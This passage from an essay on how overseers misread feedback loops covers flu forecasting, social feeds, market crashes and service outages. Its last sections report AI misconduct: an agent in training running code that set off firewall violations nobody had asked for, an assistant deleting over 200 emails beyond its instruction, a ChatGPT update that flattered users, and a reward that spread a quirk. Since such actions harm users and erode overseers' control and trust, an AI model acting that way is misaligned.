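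A rival explanation requires no change in the search service. With so many candidate terms and so few CDC figures, some terms will match by coincidence or because they also peak in winter. The engineers removed searches about high-school basketball by hand after finding that they fitted the flu figures well, but other terms with less obvious links to winter may have remained. The model's errors varied with the time of year, as they would if such terms were still included. The engineers had also left out useful information. A simple projection from old CDC figures had an average error of 0.31, compared with 0.49 for Flu Trends, and combining the two reduced the error to 0.23.

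The timing suggests that the search service is a more likely cause of the overestimates than the news. They began two months after the first announcement and more than a year before the winter that Google blamed. The model had also worked adequately during earlier flu scares. Overfitting to winter explains the 2009 failure well, but it explains less well why the estimates were nearly always too high from 2011 onwards.

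Even so, the case against the search service rests on timing and a correlation. Google announced 86 changes to search in June and July 2012 alone, so an investigator could find a change shortly before almost any error. Google also never published the 45 terms, so outsiders couldn't check whether the new features had increased those searches. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, a follow-up report by Lazer's group, describes the problems as "likely, at least in part" due to changes in the search algorithm and the decision not to use CDC reports or seasonal estimates. The news may also have sent worried people to the search page, which then amplified this external trigger by suggesting further searches about flu.

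Flu Trends comes closer than the other cases here to meeting all three requirements for an external misattribution. The engineers gave an external explanation and redesigned the model to fit it, which suggests that they believed it. Live Science reported a preliminary analysis by Lazer and colleagues in which the redesigned model still seemed to be wrong the following season. One would expect that if the news had not been the main problem, but overfitting could also explain it. The case is weakest on the first requirement, because it is probable at best that the cause was mainly internal. Whether it counts as internal also depends on whose system one means. The search features were internal to Google, but the people running Flu Trends may have had no more control over them than over the newspapers.

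### What Facebook said in public and in private

Facebook's statements about its feed are harder to interpret because the company had a reputation to defend. In January 2018 it changed the ranking to favour posts that prompted comments and other interactions between people. In a 2021 essay, *You and the Algorithm*, Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs and communications, argued that what people see in their feeds depends heavily on their own choices. The essay, subtitled "It Takes Two to Tango", also acknowledged that the company's ranking mattered.

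Later that year the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing internal documents leaked by a former employee, that Facebook's researchers had warned colleagues about the 2018 change. Political parties in Europe had told the company that the new ranking rewarded attacks on opponents. One party in Poland estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80 per cent. An experiment on individual users' feeds would miss this kind of effect.

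The documents don't prove that the ranking caused the change in tone. The Polish estimate came from the party itself, which had reasons to blame Facebook for its own attacks. If the party would have turned negative anyway, it wrongly attributed the change to Facebook, and Facebook's researchers may have accepted that explanation too readily.

The Facebook case is weak evidence that overseers misunderstand their own systems, whatever the answer to the causal question. The researchers, who were closest to the data, suspected the ranking. Clegg's job included defending the company, and the essay doesn't show whether he had seen the researchers' warnings or what he would have said about them in private.

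## Markets: what moves prices and what people say moved them

Financial markets leave good records of both price moves and the explanations given for them, because exchanges log every trade and newspapers usually explain a large move by the next morning. A newspaper seldom has a stake in the explanation, unlike Facebook when it explains its own feed. Researchers have studied the causes of price moves and the explanations people gave for them, but rarely both for the same event.

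### Matching price moves to news

In standard economic theory, share prices change because investors learn something about companies' future profits, or about the interest rates and risks that determine what those profits are worth today. Every large move should then have an external cause, and some news should accompany it.

Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988), in *What Moves Stock Prices?*, tested how much of the movement in American share prices economic news could explain. They forecast seven monthly series, including dividends, industrial production and inflation, from their past values, and treated the forecasting errors as news. This news explained about a fifth of the variation in monthly returns from 1926 to 1985. That may be an overestimate, because one of the seven series was stock market volatility, which is hardly outside news. A looser method, which also included figures for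 the following two months because investors might have foreseen them, raised the share to between 29 and 39 per cent.

The market moved by an average of 1.46 per cent on the days of 49 major political and military events, such as the attack on Pearl Harbor and the assassination of President Kennedy. The average for all days was 0.56 per cent. So such news moves prices, but not by enough, or often enough, to account for the rest of the variation.

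Later researchers have used faster data and computer-readable news. *So Many Jumps, So Few News* reports that most relevant news quickly leads to a price jump, but that the vast majority of jumps have no identifiable public news behind them. Better analysis of the news may narrow this gap. In *Which News Moves Stock Prices?*, Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues used text analysis to pick out relevant stories by type and tone, and found considerably more evidence of a strong link between news and prices.

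Trading on private information may also cause a price jump without public news. *So Many Jumps, So Few News* describes this as unlikely to explain most jumps, in a passage that Rinesi quotes in *quick link what moves the movers*. Cutler and colleagues argue that news big enough to move the whole market would almost surely appear in official statistics or press reports. Their argument is persuasive for the whole market but less so for one company, because an insider who buys its shares has good reason to hide the evidence.

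A price jump with no information behind it can still have a cause other than a feedback loop. If Maitrier and colleagues are right that large orders move prices mechanically, a pension fund that sells shares to pay its members can push the price down. That sale is external to other traders' algorithms, but it is unlikely to appear in the news. Studies that match jumps to news therefore can't establish by themselves how many jumps had internal causes.

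### The shape of a jump

Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2021), in *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, looked in price data for signs of what causes jumps. They used five years of minute-by-minute prices for 300 shares on the New York Stock Exchange, and counted a price change as a jump if it was more than about 4.4 times the share's recent volatility, adjusted for the time of day. They grouped jumps close together in time into clusters, and called a cluster news-related if it began between one minute before and four minutes after a Bloomberg story naming the company.

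The study excluded clusters that involved more than a tenth of the shares at once, since news about the whole economy might have caused them. Of the remaining 106,680 clusters, only 1,073, or about 1 per cent, were news-related. The study covered only trading hours, and most important company news comes out when the market is closed, so this figure does not measure how much news affects share prices overall.

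On average, volatility rose gradually before a jump without news, with the rise detectable for up to 75 minutes, but it hardly rose before a news-related jump. Afterwards, the average extra volatility faded roughly in proportion to 1/tᵖ, where t is the number of minutes since the shock and p was 0.40 for jumps without news and 0.68 for jumps with it. At those rates, the extra volatility an hour after a jump without news is still 19 per cent of its level at one minute, compared with 6 per cent after a news-related jump.

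This fits the idea that small price changes provoke more trading, which changes prices further, until some of these changes build up into a jump. News arrives without such a build-up. Traders may also be less uncertain once they have read the news, whereas a jump that nobody can explain leaves them nervous for longer.

The shape is less useful for diagnosing a single jump. Marcaccioli and colleagues trained a statistical classifier on clusters of at least two jumps. Given a random news-related cluster and a random other cluster, it would rate the news-related one as more likely to be external about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Suppose a classifier of roughly this quality flags two-thirds of news-related jumps and a third of the others. If 400 out of 10,000 jumps were news-related, it would flag 267 of the 400 and 3,200 of the others. Only about 8 per cent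 of the flagged jumps would be news-related, although some of the rest may have had external causes that the news database missed.

In *Riding Wavelets*, some of the same researchers (Aubrun, Morel and colleagues, 2024) analysed jumps without the news labels. They applied wavelets of several lengths to the hour before and the hour after each jump. Wavelets are short wave-shaped filters that pick out changes over a particular length of time. This gave 42 numbers describing each jump's shape, and the researchers looked for the combinations of these numbers that varied most from jump to jump. The main one measured whether most of the volatility came before or after the jump.

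Only about 4.3 per cent of the 37,452 price jumps in this study happened within three minutes of relevant news, yet about half had most of their volatility after the jump, a pattern that should indicate an external cause. The paper attributes the difference from the earlier study mainly to its inclusion of jumps that hit a whole industry at once, which made up about a quarter of the total.

Some of these industry-wide jumps surely had external causes that the labels missed. The largest simultaneous jump in the data involved 248 shares at 2:13 p.m. on 24 September 2019, when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi announced an impeachment inquiry into President Trump. A news feed organised by company would not have connected that announcement with a jump in, say, a retailer's shares.

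But Aubrun and colleagues think that many simultaneous jumps spread from one share to others. One share jumps after a build-up of its own, and traders in similar shares treat the jump as news. Those shares then jump without any build-up, so their jumps appear to have an external cause. The cause is indeed outside each of those shares, but it is inside the market as a whole. A firm that runs one algorithm in one share could therefore read the shape of a jump correctly and still not know whether it started within the market.

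The method also needs an hour of prices after the jump, so it could help an investigator the next day but not a trader who has to decide within seconds whether to stop an algorithm.

### How many price changes each one sets off

A different approach counts every small price change instead of looking for unusual ones. It uses the Hawkes process, a model of events that make further events more likely, which seismologists also apply to aftershocks. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, write it as:

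λ(t) = μ(t) + Σ h(t − tᵢ)

Here λ(t) is the expected rate of price changes at time t, and μ(t) is the background rate, which represents all outside influences. Each earlier price change, at time tᵢ, raises the rate by an amount h that fades over time. The area under h is the branching ratio n, the average number of price changes that each price change directly triggers.

Suppose n = 0.8 and 100 price changes come from outside the market. They set off 80 more, which set off 64, then about 51, and so on. The total is 100/(1 − 0.8) = 500, so each outside change leads to five changes, including itself. The market generated 400 of the 500, or 80 per cent, which equals n. The total grows quickly as n approaches 1. Each outside change leads to 10 at n = 0.9 and 20 at n = 0.95.

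Filimonov and Sornette fitted the model to S&P 500 index futures in windows of 10 to 30 minutes. Their estimate of n was about 0.3 from 1998 to early 2000 and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007 to 2010. They attribute the increase largely to the growth of algorithmic trading. Other estimates are even higher. In a simple model from *Estimation of slowly decreasing Hawkes kernels* (2014), outside events accounted for only 6 per cent of price changes in German share futures and 10 per cent in German government bond futures.

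The model that Filimonov and Sornette used counts every price change equally, whatever its size or direction, so a hundred small movements up and down count for more than one large fall. An n of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that the market itself caused 80 per cent of a decline. The model also can't distinguish several traders reacting to each other from one trader carrying out a large order in parts. If a fund sells its shares in fifty batches because of bad news, the later sales may well look like responses to the earlier ones, although the news prompted them all.

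Researchers also dispute whether the estimates are too high. If price changes arrive independently, at 100 an hour in the morning and 1,000 an hour after an announcement at noon, none of them triggers another and the true n is 0. But a model that assumes a constant background rate will count many of the afternoon changes as triggered by earlier ones, because they are bunched together. Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, simulated data of this kind and got estimates of n close to 1.

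Omi, Hirata and Aihara (2017), in *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate*, showed how much this matters in a real market. They analysed futures on Japan's Nikkei index over 122 days in 2016. When they held the background rate constant within each day, n averaged 0.81. They then tried three ways of letting the rate vary during the day. The table also gives the results for 1 February, when prices were nearly flat, and for 28 April, when prices fell sharply after the Bank of Japan disappointed investors by leaving its policy unchanged.

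| How the background rate can change | Average n | n on 1 February | n on 28 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly, with adjustments every two hours | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| With adjustments every half hour | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Rapidly, wherever the data suggest it | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

On the quiet day, the half-hourly model and the most flexible one give nearly the same result. On the day of the announcement, an analyst using the half-hourly model would have concluded that the market was generating 87 per cent of its own activity, even though an obvious outside event had just occurred. This internal misattribution would have come from a modelling choice that looks harmless on most days.

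Omi and colleagues found that the flexible model fitted the data best and gave reasonable answers on simulated data. But it may err the other way, by counting traders' reactions to each other as news. If traders alarm each other for ten minutes after an announcement, a model whose background rate can change that quickly may attribute part of their reaction to the news. Short windows cause a similar error. When something before the window began sets off a price change, the trigger is missing from the data, so the model classifies the change as external.

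These biases are central to the debate over whether markets sit close to n = 1, the point at which a cascade would sustain itself. *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) reports that estimates for S&P 500 futures approach 1 over long periods, but warns that the true dynamics may be more complicated than the model. *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality* (Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette, 2019) strongly rejects n = 1 in the markets it studied once it allows for trends and shocks. A follow-up, *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates* (Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette, 2021), found that assuming a constant background adds little to the estimate of n in windows of up to two hours, but as much as 0.3 in windows of several days.

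The shapes of jumps give the Hawkes model some support. If the influence of each price change fades as 1/t¹⁺ᶿ and n is close to 1, the theory predicts that extra volatility will fade with an exponent of 1 − θ after an external shock and 1 − 2θ after an internal one. With θ = 0.3 these are 0.7 and 0.4, very near the 0.68 and 0.40 that Marcaccioli and colleagues measured. But the theory also predicts that the build-up to an internal jump should mirror the decline, and in their data the build-up was noticeably weaker. They suggest that some jumps they classified as internal may have had external causes missing from their news database.

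The evidence that markets generate much of their own activity is strong, but the size of that share is uncertain. The estimate for the Nikkei was 41 or 81 per cent, depending on an assumption about the outside world that can't be fully checked against ordinary records. An overseer has the same difficulty separating users' habits from the effects of recommendations.

### What newspapers blamed

*What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (Baker, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) examines how journalists explained market moves on the 1,179 days from 1900 to 2023 when American shares rose or fell by at least 2.5 per cent. Trained readers classified articles from the next day's newspapers. The newspapers attributed over 36 per cent of these moves to news about government policy, 23.5 per cent to news about the economy and 11.2 per cent to news about companies. They identified no reason for 17 per cent, a share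 that has fallen over the past 90 years from about 35 to 10 per cent.

The finding that newspapers give a reason for nine moves in ten cannot be compared directly with the finding that only one jump in a hundred has news behind it, because the two cover different kinds of price move. A share that typically moves by 1.5 per cent a day moves by about 0.08 per cent in a typical minute, so Marcaccioli and colleagues would count a change of only a third of a per cent within one minute as a jump. The shares they studied jumped about 0.7 times a day on average, and no newspaper would report most of those jumps. A fall of 2.5 per cent in the whole market is much rarer and much more likely to follow a widely known event.

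Journalists don't seem to invent their explanations at random. Baker and colleagues found that moves attributed to monetary policy were much more common on the day of a Federal Reserve meeting or the day after. When an explanation implied that certain industries should have moved more than others, they generally had. Journalists also admitted ignorance more often when prices moved less. They gave no reason for 17 per cent of moves between 2 and 2.5 per cent, and for 43 per cent in a small sample of ordinary days.

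On some days, reporters had many possible explanations to choose from. When shares rose by 5 per cent on 26 December 2018, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that investors were "scratching their heads". The *New York Times* credited strong holiday shopping, and the *Los Angeles Times* offered three explanations, including a planned visit to China by an American delegation.

Baker and colleagues say they studied what triggered each move, not whether the news justified its size. Newspapers may therefore be good at naming what triggered a move while leaving out what made it larger.

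Cutler and colleagues listed the 50 largest daily moves in American shares between 1946 and 1987, with the *New York Times* explanation for each. Some had an obvious trigger, such as the outbreak of the Korean War or President Eisenhower's heart attack. On several days the newspaper said there was no good reason for the move. The researchers judged that the news it cited on most of the other days was not particularly important.

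The list's explanation for the 6.68 per cent fall on 28 May 1962 looks especially doubtful. It attributes the fall to President Kennedy forcing steel companies to withdraw a price rise, but he had done that in mid-April, more than six weeks before. The dispute may well have made investors more pessimistic, but it doesn't explain why they sold so heavily on that Monday. *Why have asset price properties changed so little in 200 years* (Bouchaud and Challet, 2016) treats the day as a forerunner of the 2010 flash crash, of comparable intensity but with only human traders. If that is right, the next morning's press would have blamed an external cause for a fall that the market generated itself. But nobody has measured how much of the fall came from investors reacting to each other, and the list reduces each article to a phrase, so it may leave out what else the reporter wrote.

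The newspaper sometimes attributed price moves to the market itself. Its explanations for the 50 moves include margin calls, which force investors who bought shares with borrowed money to sell when prices fall, and computerised selling on 3 December 1987. Reporters evidently knew that selling could lead to more selling.

### What investors blamed in 1987

On 19 October 1987 American shares lost a fifth of their value. The *New York Times* cited worries about the dollar and the trade deficit, neither of which was new. That week the economist Robert Shiller sent questionnaires to individual and institutional investors, and nearly 900 replied. He asked whether they attributed the crash mainly to investor psychology or to fundamentals such as profits and interest rates. About two-thirds of both groups chose psychology. Investors also rated the falls in share prices themselves as more important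 news than any economic story of the preceding days.

This is good evidence against assuming that people in a feedback loop always look outside it for causes. The investors answered soon after the crash, before any official inquiry had reported, and they had little reason to make excuses in a confidential survey. Players of the beer game seldom mentioned the loop, but they could not see the whole chain, whereas investors could all see the same falling prices and knew that others were watching those prices too.

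But the question allowed only two answers, and "investor psychology" can mean other investors' psychology. Someone who sold on the Monday morning and blamed the crash on panic may have meant everyone else's panic. That person would resemble the factory player who blames the distributor. The explanation would be right about the market as a whole but would leave out the part the person's own order played.

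### The quantitative funds of August 2007

The people who run trading algorithms are the closest parallels to overseers of AI systems. Between 7 and 9 August 2007, several funds that used computer models to choose shares lost heavily, even though the main American share indexes rose on two of those three days. The funds typically bought shares their models rated cheap and bet against those rated expensive, so a general rise or fall in the market should have affected them little.

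Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of MIT didn't have the funds' trading records, so they simulated a simple, similar strategy of buying shares that had just done badly and selling ones that had just done well. The strategy lost money on all three days and regained most of it on the fourth. They concluded that one or more large funds had probably sold their holdings in a hurry to raise cash or reduce risk. This would have pushed prices against every fund with similar holdings and led some of them to sell too.

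The quick recovery is the strongest part of Khandani and Lo's case. If investors had learned something bad about the companies, there would have been no particular reason for prices to return to their earlier level by Friday. But the argument is still an inference from prices, and they presented it as a hypothesis.

David Viniar, then Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, told the *Financial Times* that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, even one such day would not be expected in the lifetime of the universe, so his remark is mainly evidence that the bell curve was the wrong model. Bouchaud and Challet report that every day at least one stock in the S&P 500 moves by five standard deviations. Under a bell curve, a move that large should occur among 500 stocks about once every fourteen years.

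This kind of risk model uses past data to estimate how prices usually vary and treats the result as a property of the outside world. It doesn't account for the possibility that many other funds have used similar methods to buy the same shares and may all sell at once. Overseers who rely on the model tend to see such a sell-off as extremely bad luck, which is a sort of open-loop explanation.

Goldman's managers probably didn't believe that the losses were just extraordinary bad luck. Viniar was speaking for a bank whose clients had just lost a lot of money, which made bad luck a convenient explanation. That same month Goldman and a few outside investors put $3 billion into one of the stricken funds, which suggests they thought forced selling had temporarily pushed prices away from their proper level. Cliff Asness, who ran the rival firm AQR, told investors that the strategy had become too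 crowded and that too many people had tried to leave at once. So at least some operators recognised the feedback loop within days.

A small fund would not have been wrong to blame other funds, since it could not have prevented their selling. A large fund whose own sales moved prices had less of an excuse. Investigators would need to know who sold what, and when, to tell which funds had moved prices.

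### The flash crash of May 2010

There is better evidence about the cause of the flash crash. Filimonov and Sornette compared it with a fall of similar size nine days earlier, on 27 April 2010, when a ratings agency downgraded the debt of Greece and Portugal. Trading volume was exceptionally high on both days. On 27 April their estimate of n stayed within its normal range, as expected if news was driving prices. On 6 May it rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95 at the worst moment. In the model, that means the number of price changes produced by each outside event rose from fewer than four to twenty.

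The value of n was also already unusually high at 2:30 p.m., 15 minutes before the worst of the crash, when the pace of trading was rising no faster than it had on 27 April. If n reliably rose before crashes, it would give overseers a warning that indicates the kind of cause, which ordinary dashboards don't provide. But this evidence comes from a single crash, chosen afterwards. One in twenty readings normally exceeds the level n had passed, and a new estimate comes every five minutes, so an alarm set at that level would go off often.

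The estimate of 0.95 is also uncertain and may be too high. Filimonov and Sornette assumed a constant background rate within each window, but their later work shows that sudden changes in activity push such estimates up, and during the crash the price changed as many as 194 times in one second. Still, the estimate stayed steady on 27 April, which suggests that heavy trading alone doesn't inflate it. The regulators' account of firms passing the same contracts back and forth independently supports an internal cause. Together, this evidence leaves little doubt that a loop amplified the fall, whatever the exact value of n.

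Early news reports suggested that someone had typed "billion" instead of "million" in an order, but the regulators found no such error. Even if they had, it would have been only the trigger.

The regulators also asked trading firms what they had thought at the time, and their September 2010 report contains some of the most direct evidence about operators of algorithms. Many firms' systems had paused automatically when prices moved too fast, leaving people to decide whether to resume. Some wondered whether the price data were wrong. A number said they feared a cataclysmic event that they had not yet heard about, because so many kinds of security were falling together. Many traded less or withdrew, which left fewer buyers and worsened the falls in individual shares.

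The firms that feared a catastrophe had taken the market's reaction to itself as a sign of terrible news from outside. Their actions fit what they said, because by withdrawing they gave up the chance to buy good shares at absurdly low prices. But they told regulators this afterwards, when fear of a catastrophe was a respectable reason for having left the market. They also said they feared an unknown event, which is a weaker claim than believing that one had happened. With only minutes to decide, a firm could reasonably withdraw without deciding on a cause.

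## Incident reports: what operators first thought had gone wrong

Companies that run online services often publish a post-mortem after a serious failure, explaining what broke and how their engineers found the cause. The better ones include the explanations that turned out to be wrong, so they can show what overseers believed before anyone knew the cause.

### Suspecting an attack

Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies' sites and screens it for bots. A machine-learning model scores each request by how likely it is to be automated, using a list of traits called a feature file. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes so the model can keep up with new kinds of bot. On 18 November 2025, sites that relied on the company began returning errors, and Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

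Engineers had changed the permissions on a database, and the query that builds the feature file began returning duplicate rows. The file grew past 200 features, the limit for the software on Cloudflare's servers, which failed when it loaded the file. But the engineers were making the change gradually, so only some of the database machines produced bad files. The query ran every five minutes, and the whole network recovered or failed depending on which machine had run it. If half of the machines had the change, for example, each spell of failure or recovery would have lasted ten minutes on average.

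| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| About 11:20 | Serious errors begin |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:32–13:05 | The team investigates Workers KV, a storage service |
| 13:05 | A bypass for two services reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | The team is confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | The team stops the production of new files |
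| 14:30 | A good file is in place, and the main impact ends |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

At first, Cloudflare staff suspected a huge denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a system with traffic. Cloudflare calls the recoveries "very unusual behavior for an internal error", presumably because broken software tends to stay broken. In the internal chat, staff worried it was the latest in a recent run of very large attacks. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also went down. This was a coincidence, but it led some of the team to think an attacker was targeting both Cloudflare's systems and the status page.

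Cloudflare doesn't say what ended the suspicion of an attack, but one of the main reasons for it disappeared when the fluctuation stopped, once every database machine had the new permissions. ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors internet services, saw errors that indicate a server failing to process requests rather than a network connection problem. An overloaded server can also produce these errors, so they didn't rule out an attack. The timing of the recoveries might have been a better clue, since an attacker has no obvious reason to keep to a five-minute schedule.

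The attack theory can't account for all of the roughly two hours between the first alert and the correct diagnosis. The team spent much of that time trying to repair the wrong part of Cloudflare, Workers KV, which was failing only because it depended on the broken software. The published timeline doesn't show how many people pursued the attack theory, or for how long.

The case nearly meets all three requirements for external misattribution. The cause was certainly internal, and staff raised the attack theory in a private chat during the outage, when they had no public audience to persuade. The belief requirement is only partly met, because staff suspected an attack but were not sure.

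The network's failures had no effect on the next feature file, however, so this was not a feedback loop. A small loop appeared during the recovery, after the engineers had found the original fault. Between 14:40 and 15:30, customers who had been unable to log in to Cloudflare's dashboard all tried again, and their repeated attempts overloaded it.

Suspecting an attack was reasonable. SecurityWeek describes an earlier outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud service that began with a denial-of-service attack, which a bug in Microsoft's own defences then amplified. Staff who blamed the attacker for that outage would have correctly identified the trigger but missed the bug's contribution.

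The behaviour of an AI agent that can run code can look like the work of an intruder. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a case in which a team was training such an agent on Alibaba Cloud when a firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The researchers first treated this as a conventional security incident, such as a badly configured network control or a break-in. But the violations recurred with no clear pattern in time. When the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with the training logs, they found that the violations coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, though nobody had instructed it to take the actions that caused them.

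This case is closer to the subject than the Cloudflare case, because the overseers were watching an AI system and the system's own behaviour had set off the alarm. But one of the team's two initial suspicions was a badly configured control, which would have been the team's own fault, so only the other was an external cause. The team doesn't say which it thought more likely or how long it took to find the answer.

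Overseers who have read a lot of security research may be too quick to suspect outsiders. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents involving AI agents. Researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in which an outsider hides instructions in material the agent reads, but harm in practice came mostly from the agents' own decisions. One assistant, told only to suggest which emails to delete, lost that instruction when it condensed its record of the conversation, and then deleted more than 200 emails. The mailbox's owner might easily have suspected a hacker, although the catalogue doesn't record what the owner thought.

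### Complaints that looked like ordinary variation

In August 2025 some users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the decline to three bugs. The first appeared on 5 August and sent about 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. The other two followed on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers made the first bug much worse, and in the worst hour on 31 August it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. Engineers corrected the routing on 4 September.

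According to Anthropic, the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. The company began to investigate in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. Its regular tests had not picked up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

The complaints seemed contradictory. Each bug produced different symptoms, and a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. Even when complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them to that day's routing change.

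This was an external misattribution only if staff had settled on an explanation for the complaints. Anthropic's own wording suggests they had not, since it describes them as unsure whether the complaints meant anything. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) says more strongly that the problem "initially appeared as normal performance variation", which reads as a mistaken belief. Either way, the company didn't begin its investigation until about three weeks after the first bug.

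Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, again describes early complaints, this time about the company's programming agent, as hard to tell from normal variation, and again finds three internal causes. On 4 March the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. On 26 March it released a change that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after an hour without activity. A bug cleared it at every later turn as well, so the model kept losing the record of why it was doing things. On 16 April the company added an instruction to write less, which made the model's programming worse.

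Two unrelated experiments hid the forgetting bug from staff who tried to reproduce it, and the staff took more than a week to find it. The software developer Simon Willison commented that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems" (Willison, 2026). He was referring to the software around the model, since the models themselves had not changed. Anthropic started investigating sooner this time, by early March and within weeks at most of the first change, but it didn't reverse that change until 7 April.

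OpenAI had investigated similar complaints about its programming agent, Codex, and reached a different conclusion. Users thought Codex had deteriorated around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025. OpenAI assigned some engineers to the question full-time, moved all its staff onto the version that customers used, and removed more than 60 settings that might have been interfering. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI found no large fault that would explain a steady decline.

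Codex's operators did find some small faults. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer had affected fewer than one session in 400. But people were also using Codex differently. They connected more tools to it, and more of their sessions ran so long that Codex had to summarise the conversation and start afresh, which makes it less accurate.

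So users who thought the model had deteriorated may partly have been noticing the effects of their own habits. That would make this an internal misattribution, but by users rather than the system's overseers. The example is imperfect because the small faults were real and OpenAI had encouraged longer sessions by adding the summarising feature. OpenAI also had an interest in finding little wrong with its product, although its best engineers spent a week on the question, which suggests the company took it seriously.

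### Goblins and flattery

Some of OpenAI's other reports describe feedback loops in training. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 per cent. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), this didn't look especially alarming at the time. A few months later, goblins became much more common in GPT-5.4's answers, and the company looked for a cause.

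OpenAI reasoned that if the model were only reflecting an internet-wide trend of joking about goblins, the mentions would be spread fairly evenly across ChatGPT. Instead, 66.7 per cent of them appeared in responses to users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for only 2.5 per cent of all responses. On average, a response in that style contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

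That comparison is not conclusive, because people who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI's next test was more convincing because it compared the model's answers to the same training task, so differences between users could not explain the result. Some of the answers mentioned goblins or gremlins and others did not. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward for a nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures.

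The habit also spread to answers outside the Nerdy style. OpenAI says that the rewarded answers mentioned goblins, that it reused some of the model's answers as examples in later training, and that the model learned from them to mention goblins more. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the habit too, and OpenAI had to add an instruction telling it to stop.

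The goblin case shows that a real loop in an AI system can run for months while its overseers can see the symptom. On the published evidence, the overseers didn't mistake the loop for an external cause. OpenAI considered an outside trend as an explanation and rejected it, and doesn't say that anyone had believed it.

In a more serious case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter its users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it was clear by Sunday the 27th that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

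Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone looked for the cause outside the company. Staff had just changed something, and the effect followed quickly. Cloudflare's engineers had also changed their database minutes before the errors began, but the errors came and went, which made the connection harder to see.

Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI mistakenly went by the users in a small comparison test, who seemed to like it. The update had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this probably contributed, since people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

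The company was right that users liked the model. But part of the training had rewarded the model for winning approval, so a good result in the comparison test was weaker evidence of quality than it seemed.

### Retries, providers and "too much demand"

The most common loop in OpenAI's outage reports is the one Isaacs and colleagues simulated, in which failed requests lead to more requests. OpenAI (2026) describes a "feedback loop" in an outage on 3 February. OpenAI's reports on an outage the next day and another in April describe similar amplification.

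| Outage in 2026 | Trigger | Amplifier | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | OpenAI changed a configuration | Users' software retried failed logins | 51 minutes in most regions, nearly 3 hours in one |
| 4 February | The cloud provider took a copy of a database offline for maintenance | OpenAI's own services retried failed requests | 53 minutes |
| 20 April | An internal system was briefly disrupted | Retries, caching and routing added to the overload | About 1 hour 40 minutes |

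OpenAI attributes the outage on 4 February to its cloud provider's routine maintenance of one database copy and to a problem in its own system that amplified the effect. The maintenance alone does not explain why as many as 18 per cent of requests returned errors. None of the three reports mentions what engineers thought at first, so they are evidence of loops but not of misattribution.

"Too much demand" is another explanation that can be only partly true. On 10 February, according to OpenAI, traffic exceeded the capacity available for one of its models. But the company had moved some of that capacity elsewhere, and the capacity had not fully recovered. The system might otherwise have handled the demand.

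Software can also mislead its users about the cause of a failure. During an outage on 2 June, Codex rejected customers' requests with the standard error code for sending too many. OpenAI later said that a configuration change had overloaded a shared internal system, and that the part of Codex that counts requests had malfunctioned. A customer who trusted the error code would have blamed their own heavy use, and the customer's AI agent might have slowed down or given up.

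Operators are sometimes right to blame an external cause. OpenAI attributes a long outage on 23 July to a failure during network maintenance at an infrastructure provider. The fault was internal to Microsoft, whose account, as reported by the technology site Petri, describes a bug that caused its maintenance system to remove network routes from more devices than its engineers had intended.

A second wave of errors came that day when the provider's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks began dropping traffic. OpenAI doesn't say what triggered the defences. If they misclassified traffic returning after the outage as an attack, this was the same error Cloudflare's staff made, but it didn't depend on human judgement.

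### What companies choose to publish

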